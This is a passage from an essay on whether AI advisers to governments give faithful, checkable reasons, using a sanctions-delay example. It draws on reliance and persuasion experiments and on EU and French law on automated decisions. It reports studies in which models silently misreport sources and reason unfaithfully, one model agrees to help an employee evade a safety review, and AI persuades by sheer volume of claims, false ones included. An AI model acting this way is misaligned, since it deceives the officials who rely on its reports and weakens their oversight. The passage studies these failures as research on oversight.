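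An adviser also has to report its sources' claims accurately. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models handled sources they were inclined to object to. In 65 per cent of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. When GPT-4o misreported a source, its reasoning usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the change. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully in 81 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but the problem is serious for a foreign ministry, which needs to know exactly what the target of its sanctions is claiming, especially when the claims are false.

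### When a government needs the real reasons

If officials can verify every premise and step of the case for delay, it gives ministers good reasons to wait, whatever produced the recommendation. The adviser's real reasons matter more when officials can't check everything, as with the forecast that both votes will pass. If the adviser's confidence in that forecast came from the prime minister's preference and not from the party statements it cited, officials would be wrong to rely on the forecast. Officials also need the real reasons to know what would change the advice. If the adviser recommended delay for reasons unrelated to the votes, it may keep recommending delay after one of them fails.

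The hardest problem is what the adviser leaves out. Suppose that 20 equally important considerations bear on the sanctions decision, and that 8 favour delay and 12 oppose it. The adviser presents three of the 8. Officials check them thoroughly and confirm that all three are true, but the 20 considerations together still favour acting on Monday.

An adviser that looks for reasons to support delay can easily find three sound ones whether 8 or 16 of the 20 reasons favour it, so officials can learn almost nothing about the other 17 from those three. They might still take them as a sign that most of the others also favour delay, which would be sensible if the adviser had picked its reasons at random. Three random picks would all favour delay about 5 per cent of the time if 8 of the 20 did, and 49 per cent of the time if 16 did.

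Faithfulness wouldn't solve this, because an adviser that had considered only those three reasons could report them honestly and still give bad advice. If the considerations weren't equally important, another adviser might weigh all 20, correctly conclude that the allied votes outweighed everything else, and give the right advice while mentioning only three to save ministers' time.

### Finding what the adviser left out

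A government could require the adviser to state the strongest reasons against its own recommendation and explain why they don't prevail. Ministers would then see at least some of the 12 considerations against delay. But the adviser chooses the objections and may choose ones that are easy to answer. Officials could test the adviser, as they could the critic in a debate, on old files with planted problems, such as a letter showing that the target has already found another supplier.

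A second adviser could list the considerations on both sides without seeing the first adviser's recommendation. The aim would be to find what the first adviser's argument omits, whereas a critic in a debate attacks the argument presented.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of how much both advisers have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Suppose each adviser lists six objections to delay, and three appear on both lists. The second adviser has found half of the first adviser's objections. If its six objections are also half of all the objections, there are about 12 in total. The two lists together contain nine, so both advisers have missed about three.

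This estimate will be too low if both advisers tend to list the same obvious points, as models trained on similar text probably do. A model from another developer would be safer, as would a group of officials who write their list before reading the adviser's.

Officials can also ask questions that the adviser didn't choose, by changing the file and asking for advice again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, the names of two values, "max" and "min", led a model to misdescribe a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30. In another case, the system found that a model was willing to help an employee evade a safety review because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold".

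A cabinet office could run the sanctions file through the AI adviser 30 times unchanged and 30 times with a single change. The adviser's paper states that the cabinet should act now if either vote looks lost. If officials change the file so that one vote looks lost and the adviser still recommends delay in 27 of 30 runs, the stated condition didn't reflect how it reaches its advice. Officials could also change only the prime minister's known preference. If the recommendation switches, that preference influences the advice and the paper left it out.

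They could also ask separately whether delay is better than acting on Monday and whether acting on Monday is better than delay. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats giving the same answer to contradictory questions, with different arguments for each, as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Such tests are cheap, since each of Karvonen's investigations cost about $1 to $2 in computing, though a long policy file would cost more.

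Tools that look inside the model are less dependable so far. Sarfati and colleagues found that a simple program that read their forecasting model's internal activity predicted which way a forecast had moved in 84 per cent of cases, including many in which the change was not evident in the written reasoning. But Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools of this general kind, and none helped it predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The tools usually identified the relevant ideas but almost never showed a causal link between them.

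Repeated questions reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to test. Removing documents one at a time shows which ones the adviser relied on, but it can't reveal a consideration that appears in none of them, such as the target's large holdings of the government's own bonds.

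## Whether reasons help people tell good advice from bad

An official given honest and complete reasons still has to judge whether the advice is good. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by how often people follow good advice and how often they reject bad advice. Both rates are necessary because, if an adviser is usually right, people who follow it more often will make better decisions without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

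*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by results. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI system 99.999 per cent, she should follow the system when she is unsure, and she did nothing wrong if that turns out to be the one case in 100,000 where it fails. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people follow whichever they can expect to do better, their own judgement or the system. That is a fairer way to judge a single cabinet decision, but over hundreds of experimental cases, the rates at which people accept correct advice and wrong advice are still the clearest sign of whether reasons expose mistakes.

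Spotting bad advice is also only part of making a good decision. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who identify pictures correctly 80 and 50 per cent of the time. The AI system advising them is right only 10 per cent of the time, but they can always tell when it is. Both rely on it perfectly, yet Avery is right 82 per cent of the time and Blake 55. Most experiments offer only two answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one has found the right one. But a cabinet that rightly rejects a six-week delay to its sanctions could still choose something worse.

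### Advice alone and advice with reasons

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The system was a simple statistical program, much older in design than a language model. Half saw only the system's answer, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

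Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that the system got eight right and eight wrong, which means anyone who followed all its advice would have scored 50 per cent. Among people who saw only the system's answer, accuracy fell from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it. Buijsman treats this as a case of people ignoring a much more accurate adviser, but he relies on the system's 86 per cent accuracy on reviews in general.

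The more revealing figures show what people did when the system disagreed with them.

| What people saw | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 30% | 28% |
| Its answer and the highlighted words | 39% | 31% |

People who saw only the answer switched almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were hardly telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy fell after the advice, while accuracy in the group shown highlights rose by about 2.5 points, and the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The highlights helped by persuading people to accept more good advice, but didn't help them reject more bad advice.

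An experiment with a recent language model had a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed used-car advertisements to 240 people with experience of buying or assessing such cars. Participants judged whether each price was reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw a short written explanation, and some saw two further verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications.

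| What people saw in addition | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because people followed the model more often and it was usually right. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The separate verdicts made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate adviser, separate verdicts would do more harm than good once the adviser was right less than about 55 per cent of the time. Written explanations would do more harm than good once it was right less than about a third of the time.

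These participants would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had followed every recommendation. The most successful group, which saw both the verdicts and the explanations, was right only 66.9 per cent of the time. With or without explanations, the advice that people accepted was right about 78 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the advice as a whole. In the earlier cost model, checkable advice could be the best option only if officials caught at least about 58 per cent of bad advice. People who read GPT-5.1's explanations caught 38 per cent, and they also rejected a quarter of the good advice.

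The separate verdicts misled people. Seeing that the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed made people more willing to follow the advice, but seeing that they disagreed had no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no sign that the advice was more likely to be right. Outside the laboratory it often is, but a cabinet whose adviser reports that its trade analysis and its political analysis both favour delay may find the agreement more reassuring than it should.

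A used-car buyer has about a minute and no staff to help, and the explanations in the experiment were short. Officials can do much more with an explanation that names two parliamentary votes and supplies the calendars. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the paragraph of reasons that a chatbot adds to its answer, but weak evidence about reasons that people can check.

### Good advice that people ignore

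People also make many errors by rejecting correct advice. In the hotel study, people who started with the wrong answer and then received the right one without explanation kept their own 70 per cent of the time. In the car study, more than two thirds of the decisions to overrule the model were mistakes.

One likely reason is that people know the grounds for their own opinion but can't see the grounds for the adviser's, so their own looks better supported. They may also be too confident. Buijsman discusses research by He and colleagues in which people did worse than the AI system whatever its accuracy, a result linked to people overestimating their own performance. If people discount unexplained advice in this way, reasons are useful even when they expose no mistakes, because they make people more likely to accept good advice. The highlighted words raised acceptance of right answers by nine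 percentage points in the hotel study, and GPT-5.1's explanations raised it by about five.

Stating how often an adviser has been right, which a supporter of opaque advice might prefer to giving reasons, seems to have surprisingly little effect on whether people follow it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Feedback on its actual performance had a somewhat larger effect. People agreed with it 85 to 90 per cent of the time after seeing it get everything right, and about 75 per cent of the time after seeing it get 55 per cent right. A long, well-documented record may therefore not persuade ministers to follow a very good adviser or to stop following a mediocre one.

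People don't always discount AI advice. Buijsman also cites a study by Klingbeil and colleagues of risky financial choices, in which people followed advice because it came from an AI system, even when it contradicted their own assessment and the information in front of them. So a government can't assume that its officials will trust AI advice too much, or too little. It would have to measure how often they wrongly follow the advice and how often they wrongly ignore it.

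### Less effort with a better adviser

Reasons can't help people who have stopped reading them. In a study by Dell'Acqua that Buijsman recounts, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. Aghion and Tirole's model similarly predicts that a leader with a better-informed adviser will make less effort, but the recruiters cut their effort so much that their results suffered.

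More experienced recruiters did better than novices with the weaker system, mostly because they relied more on their own judgment, but for the same reason they did worse with the stronger one. A veteran trade official might likewise improve on the advice of a mediocre sanctions adviser but make an excellent adviser's advice worse.

Language models may make it easier still to stop thinking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's output with hardly any scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 people took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. According to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, in *"Cognitive surrender"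 leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the AI system's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time.

This is striking because the answers were easy to check. Anyone can add 10p to £1.10 and see that the total is too high. The figures don't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer, so they can't show that reasons made matters worse. But they suggest that officials won't necessarily check advice just because they can. A foreign ministry would need to assign the checking to named analysts and look at what they found.

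*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely individual results are spread). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better.

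Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then had AI agents do a similar review of 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Almost none of these papers were in the first review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough for the average result with AI to beat about 70 per cent of results without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they agree well with the earlier review.

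Experiments in which the system explained its answers showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments in which it did not. The larger gains may not mean that explanations helped people judge the advice, because if the system is better than the people, anything that makes them follow it more will produce such gains. The two groups of experiments also differed in many other ways. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

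Results were better on both measures when people and AI divided the work. In the sanctions case, the system could estimate how a ban would affect trade while diplomats judged whether the allied coalition would hold, and neither would have to check the other's whole argument. Officials would have fewer occasions to follow or overrule the system, though someone would still have to combine the two parts.

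### Persuasion by volume

The experiments so far used questions with right answers. Policy questions often have none, so an adviser with many arguments may win people over whatever the merits of its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current language models are, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute.

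In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Other participants discussed something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

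The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different kinds of human persuader. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6p per person, and an AI system increased them by 21.3p.

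The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

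Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they moved opinions, compared with only 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. There is no sign in these figures that people discounted the false claims, though 13 averages can't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier research with similar findings, in which rich factual detail did more to persuade people than tailoring the message to them or using a larger model.

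This is a problem for the checkability rule, because a long list of specific, factual premises satisfies it. An analyst who needed ten minutes to check each of 37 claims would spend more than six hours checking a conversation that lasted about 15 minutes. Ministers who received all 37 claims and checked none would probably feel better informed than ministers who received a bare recommendation, and they might be easier to mislead.

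A government could reduce the danger by letting the adviser make only as many claims as its officials have time to test. For the sanctions paper, those might be the two vote dates, the import shares and the evidence on stockpiling. Officials would still have to look for what the adviser had left out.

The experiments are limited evidence about advisers, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade, and the participants were members of the public with no duty to check what they were told. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers followed up after five to ten months. This fading protects a cabinet less than an electorate, because ministers who hear the case for delay may have to decide within days.

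### Reasons that people can use to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often disappoint because they help only when they let people verify the answer. They use a maze as an example. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, so she can benefit from the system's help even if it makes more mistakes than she does.

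Most explanations in experiments don't let the reader verify the system's answer. For example, a system that classifies film reviews may highlight "the special effects wowed me" to explain why it calls a review positive. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the system, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

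To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer:

- In 24 cases they didn't. In 21 of these, people with explanations failed to beat the better of the person and the system alone. In the other three they succeeded, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence.
- In five cases they did, and each time people with explanations beat both the person and the system alone. The tasks were a maze, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

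Five out of five is impressive when combinations of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two. But after the results were known, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the five tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their comparison also doesn't show what share of the bad advice people caught.

The maze also shows what kind of reasons a cabinet would need. Fok and Weld describe a version with three exits, where the question is which is nearest. They expect that seeing a path to the recommended exit would hardly help a person, because another exit might be closer, but that seeing the shortest paths to all three would help. Nobody has tested this, but a sound case for a six-week delay is like a path to one exit, and ministers would also need the cases for the alternatives to compare them.

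Checking an explanation can also show that it is wrong without showing that the advice is wrong. If the system's path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation fails, but there may be another way through. Similarly, if officials find that one of the allied votes isn't in the calendar, they have good grounds to reject the argument for delay, though delay might still be the right policy for another reason.

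*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people use evidence when they have it. In the study, 208 people fact-checked claims with a language model's verdict and its stated certainty in front of them. Some also saw a written explanation, and everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Most said the documents were the most useful thing they had, whether the model was right or wrong. But people with a written explanation opened the documents less often, and mainly went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

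A smooth explanation can therefore reduce checking even when the evidence is one click away. It would be unwise for officials to check the evidence only when something in the explanation seems wrong, because the cases that matter most are those where a bad argument looks good. They could instead read the customs tables before the adviser's argument.

In a trial run of the same study, participants with unlimited time became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI system. Warren and colleagues then set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether they would use the system's verdict, instead of whether the claim was true. These changes made sense for a study of AI advice, but the trial run is encouraging for a government that can give its analysts several days.

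Merely listing sources may affect whether people follow advice. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed fewer wrong answers when a language model named its sources, although they opened any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had vetted the sources for quality, so people may have just trusted the names. Respectable sources that didn't support the argument might have reassured them just as well.

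The most direct evidence that an explanation can expose bad advice comes from explanations that contradict themselves. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. If a sanctions paper puts the second vote in week five on one page and week eight on another, officials have a reason to check the advice. This protection will probably weaken as language models produce more consistent explanations, because a consistent argument for a mistake contains no such warning.

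Highlighted words and short written explanations did not help people detect bad advice. In the two experiments that measured detection, the rate fell by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasons that let people verify the answer and explanations with visible contradictions did better, but how much they improved detection is unknown.

### What is missing for ministers and senior advisers

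Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and the recruiters were the closest to government officials. Reasons could be more useful to ministers and their senior advisers, who have staff who can ring the customs office to check them. They could also be less useful, because ministers and advisers have political motives for wanting a particular answer, and a minister who already favours delay may accept three weak arguments for it. Knowledge of the subject probably helps, but perhaps not much. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among people who knew less.

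A government could test its own officials without great expense. It could have an AI adviser write recommendations from old policy files whose flaws are now well known, some sound and some based on the flaw. Officials would have a day to accept or reject each one, with half of them getting bare recommendations and half getting checkable reasons as well. If reasons raised the share of bad advice that officials rejected from 40 to 60 per cent, about 95 verdicts on bad advice per group would give a good chance of detecting the rise. That is 24 officials per group if each sees four bad recommendations. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 per cent would take about 1,500 verdicts per group, but an improvement that small would leave officials well short of the 58 per cent in the cost model.

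Such a test would cover only the analysts who check the advice, and their doubts still have to reach the people who decide. An analyst may discover that the second vote has slipped to week nine and write a page about it, which a senior adviser shortens to "some uncertainty over timing" before it goes to the cabinet. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to count how many of the flaws that analysts find are still recognisable in the paper that ministers read.

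## What the law on automated decisions requires, and what carries over to advice

Most laws that require explanations of automated decisions give the right to an explanation to the people affected, such as a customer refused credit. An official who gets poor reasons from an AI adviser usually has no such right. But courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation and what happens when part of it is secret, and a government writing rules for AI advice would face the same questions.

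### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the courts call CK, based on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

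An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the firm disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. By then there were clear signs that the firm's account was untrue as well as incomplete. The firm had sent her a score showing very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Austrian judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the firm had to disclose. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This is a process explanation, and the words "actually applied" mean that it must be faithful. The firm must explain how it reached the score but needn't justify the score by showing that it was sensible.

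However complex its calculations are, the firm has to describe in plain language which of the customer's data it used and how. Giving her the formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let her give her side and contest the decision.

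An expert in the Vienna case thought CK should get the formula, the value given to her for each factor, and a list of the scores the same rule had produced over twelve months, so that she could verify the firm's account. The Court of Justice didn't require all this, but it held that the firm must explain why the score it sent her differed from the real one. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, though her right to test whether it is true is weaker. Officials who want reasons they can check would need something closer to what the expert proposed.

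A firm that claims trade secrecy has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law was incompatible with this requirement because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment makes opaque systems risky to use, though it doesn't ban them. A credit agency that scored customers with a large language model would struggle to describe the principles the model had actually applied, and it could not use the model's complexity as an excuse.

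The duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone company had refused the contract, because of the ruling in an earlier German case, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. A court had asked whether a credit agency makes an automated decision when it only calculates a score on which somebody else relies heavily, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that it does. Whether something is advice or a decision therefore depends partly on how people use it. By the same reasoning, a cabinet that approved nearly every recommendation from its AI adviser could hardly claim that the system only advised.

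### Decisions that a person makes with a machine's help

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a right that comes closer to the case of advice. A person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects her. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from Agent Liability EU, points out that this right also applies when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

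It is uncertain whether this right applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that shortly before then, the EU postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

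Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on the most natural reading people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed Section 1, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, and the right applies to nothing, until December 2027. A court may have to settle this. The developer's duty to supply instructions for interpreting the system's output is also postponed, so an organisation that wanted to give an explanation might lack the information it needed.

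Even once Article 86 clearly applies, it won't cover the sanctions advice, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include advising ministers on foreign policy.

### The French rule on algorithms that rewrite themselves

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, came close to adopting the checkability rule for decisions about individuals. Its decision 2018-765 DC concerned a law that let public authorities make such decisions with an algorithm alone. Opponents objected that some algorithms learn and revise their own rules, so an authority might not know which rules it had applied. The Council upheld the law because of three safeguards:

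- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't do so without revealing a secret that the law protects, it can't rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone. She can also go to court, and the judge can demand the algorithm's features.
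- The algorithm can't use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions.

The Council added that an authority must understand and control the algorithm, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions.

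This resembles the checkability rule because an authority that can't explain the algorithm is not allowed to rely on it. But officials only have to understand the algorithm, not test whether its answer is right, and they could fully understand an algorithm that follows a foolish rule. The restrictions also cover only decisions that the algorithm makes alone, so they would not apply to a cabinet, where ministers always make the formal decision, even if the ministers never disagreed with the adviser.

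Today's language models fit the French categories awkwardly. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so the restriction on self-revising algorithms might not apply. The duty to explain in detail would be much harder to satisfy. The Council also assumed that the authority sets the rules and criteria in advance. A tax office can do that, but a cabinet can't do it for a dispute it has never faced.

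The requirement to validate changes would carry over easily. A cabinet office could refuse to let a developer replace the model behind its adviser until officials had tested the new version. This would partly answer the objection that a long record is weak evidence about a system whose makers keep changing it.

### Reasons that people can use

Administrative law often requires an agency to justify a decision rather than describe the process behind it. In the United States, an agency proposing a rule generally has to publish a notice that explains why the rule is needed, the agency's legal authority and its reasons, and then invite comments. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which sought comments in 2017 on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. If the agency had asked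 only whether providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have known what to consider. Once people have the agency's reasons, they can ask whether those reasons are good and how the change would affect them.

This is closer to advice than a right to an explanation afterwards is, because people see the reasons while the agency can still change its mind. Anyone with relevant knowledge can respond, as probation staff did when they objected to Transforming Rehabilitation. The agency may still hear the objections and go ahead anyway, as happened in that case.

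Vredenburgh bases a general right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to put their interests to those in charge, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. She illustrates its absence with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer a charge nobody will state. People's interest in self-advocacy is strongest in institutions they can't realistically avoid and where others have authority over them, such as courts and welfare offices.

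She thinks evidence of unfairness isn't enough, because most people can't recognise what it shows. Kyle Behm applied for low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination against someone with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could dispute it.

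She argues for two kinds of explanation. One gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or show that someone has misapplied it. The other describes what generally causes the outcome, so that people know what to change. Neither has to reveal what motivated a particular decision.

The Australian welfare system Robodebt shows why knowing the general method can be enough to spot a mistake. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 during one summer and nothing for the rest of the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having worked all winter while she claimed benefits. Once she knows about the averaging, she can see the mistake without being told how the computer processed her file.

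One objection to requiring explanations is that simple ones may be too vague to use, detailed ones may need an expert to interpret, and ones tailored to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help. A simpler model that imitates an opaque one could supply the general description. This is much less plausible for a language model that gives policy advice than for a credit score, because the language model's answers don't reduce to a short list of rules.

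### Dependence on experts and officials

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that common forms of explanation can weaken the people they are meant to help. The EU judgment suggested giving a customer a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how a change in her data would have changed the result. This helps her get what she wants, but she has to accept it on authority, because she can't see why the change matters or whether the system is any good.

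Whoever chooses which counterfactual to give an applicant also gains power over her. Suppose she needs 60 points for a loan and has 54. Three more years at her address, closing two credit cards or moving to another district would each add the six points she needs. All three explanations would be true, but the lender decides which to mention. The stakes are higher in Pamuk's example of software that assesses whether children are at risk. Parents told to move house or start mental health treatment to keep their child would have little choice but to try, even if the advice made no sense to them.

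Disclosing how a system works makes people dependent in another way, because they need experts to interpret what is disclosed. Parameters and charts of influential factors mean little to most citizens, and officials often don't understand them either. The experts frequently come from the companies that built the system, and they have interests of their own and can choose what to emphasise. Pamuk accepts that disclosure is better than total secrecy, provided other institutions can check the experts. The free experts Vredenburgh proposes would spare individuals the cost, but people would still be dependent unless the experts were independent of both the government and the developer.

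This criticism applies to ministers as much as to citizens. The sanctions adviser states that, without new allies, it would recommend acting on Monday. A minister who can't test that condition takes it on authority, as a loan applicant does. The adviser may also have mentioned the allied votes but not that a rise in the target's grain reserves would have reversed its advice too. If the foreign ministry then asks the developer to interpret the system's workings, the developer becomes a second adviser whom nobody has checked.

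Pamuk would have governments justify the whole system instead of concentrating on individual outputs. They would explain why it pursues a particular aim, how well its training achieved that aim, and who gains and loses from its use. People would settle the standards for this justification politically. A cabinet could reasonably do this for its AI adviser. Parliament could ask whether the developer trained the system to avoid war, protect exports or please its users. It could object to the answer without understanding neural networks, but it would not learn whether six weeks was the right delay.

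### Advice serves the person who decides

CK needed a legal right because she had no other power over Dun & Bradstreet. A cabinet is the adviser's customer, so it can write its demands into the contract. It could require the developer to hand over test results, keep old versions available and disclose what the system was rewarded for in training. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* recommends using public contracts to make such demands, and cites a study in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI by American federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. It also warns that governments sometimes promise vendors not to treat their tools as ordinary public records. A cabinet that accepts such terms gives up some of the power it has as a customer.

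Ministers can also reject advice without proving it wrong, but it is hard for them to know when they should. The explanation that CK won would not help them much with this. A person applying for credit could use such an explanation to correct an error in her file, but a true account of what influenced the sanctions adviser wouldn't tell ministers whether the sanctions would work.

The people the sanctions affect are in a different position. An exporter of machine parts can't opt out of her government's foreign policy, so on Vredenburgh's grounds she has a claim to know which goods the ban covers, why, and how to apply for an exemption. The cabinet, rather than the adviser, owes her this, and a justification would be enough. She has no obvious claim to know how the system compared eight start dates.

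Individual rights also fail to cover much of what is at stake in a cabinet decision. The Knight Institute essay objects that the right to explanation has made accountability for algorithms a matter of one person and one decision, and has left out the public. Sanctions that slightly raise every household's fuel bill, for example, may give nobody a strong individual case. Lazar's publicity requirement fits such decisions better because it concerns what the whole political community can find out.

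### Rules for many cases and reasons for one

Duties to explain work best when an institution applies the same rule many times. The Vienna expert could ask for twelve months of scores because Dun & Bradstreet had scored many people in the same way. If two customers with nearly identical records had received very different scores, something would have been wrong. A cabinet deciding on sanctions, by contrast, does not have a year of comparable decisions to check its decision against.

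Some government work does have this form. A ministry that uses AI advice on 3,000 export licences a year could publish the rules it intends to follow, explain each refusal and compare similar applications. The existing duties would carry over with few changes.

An explanation can defeat a strategic decision if an adversary reads it. A loan applicant benefits from knowing what would change the lender's answer, because she may improve her finances. A state facing sanctions could use the same kind of information to undermine them. The cabinet's condition that it will act at once if either allied vote looks lost makes the advice checkable, but if the cabinet published it, the target could estimate how long it had to stockpile, or decide which parliament to pressure.

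### Secret reasons

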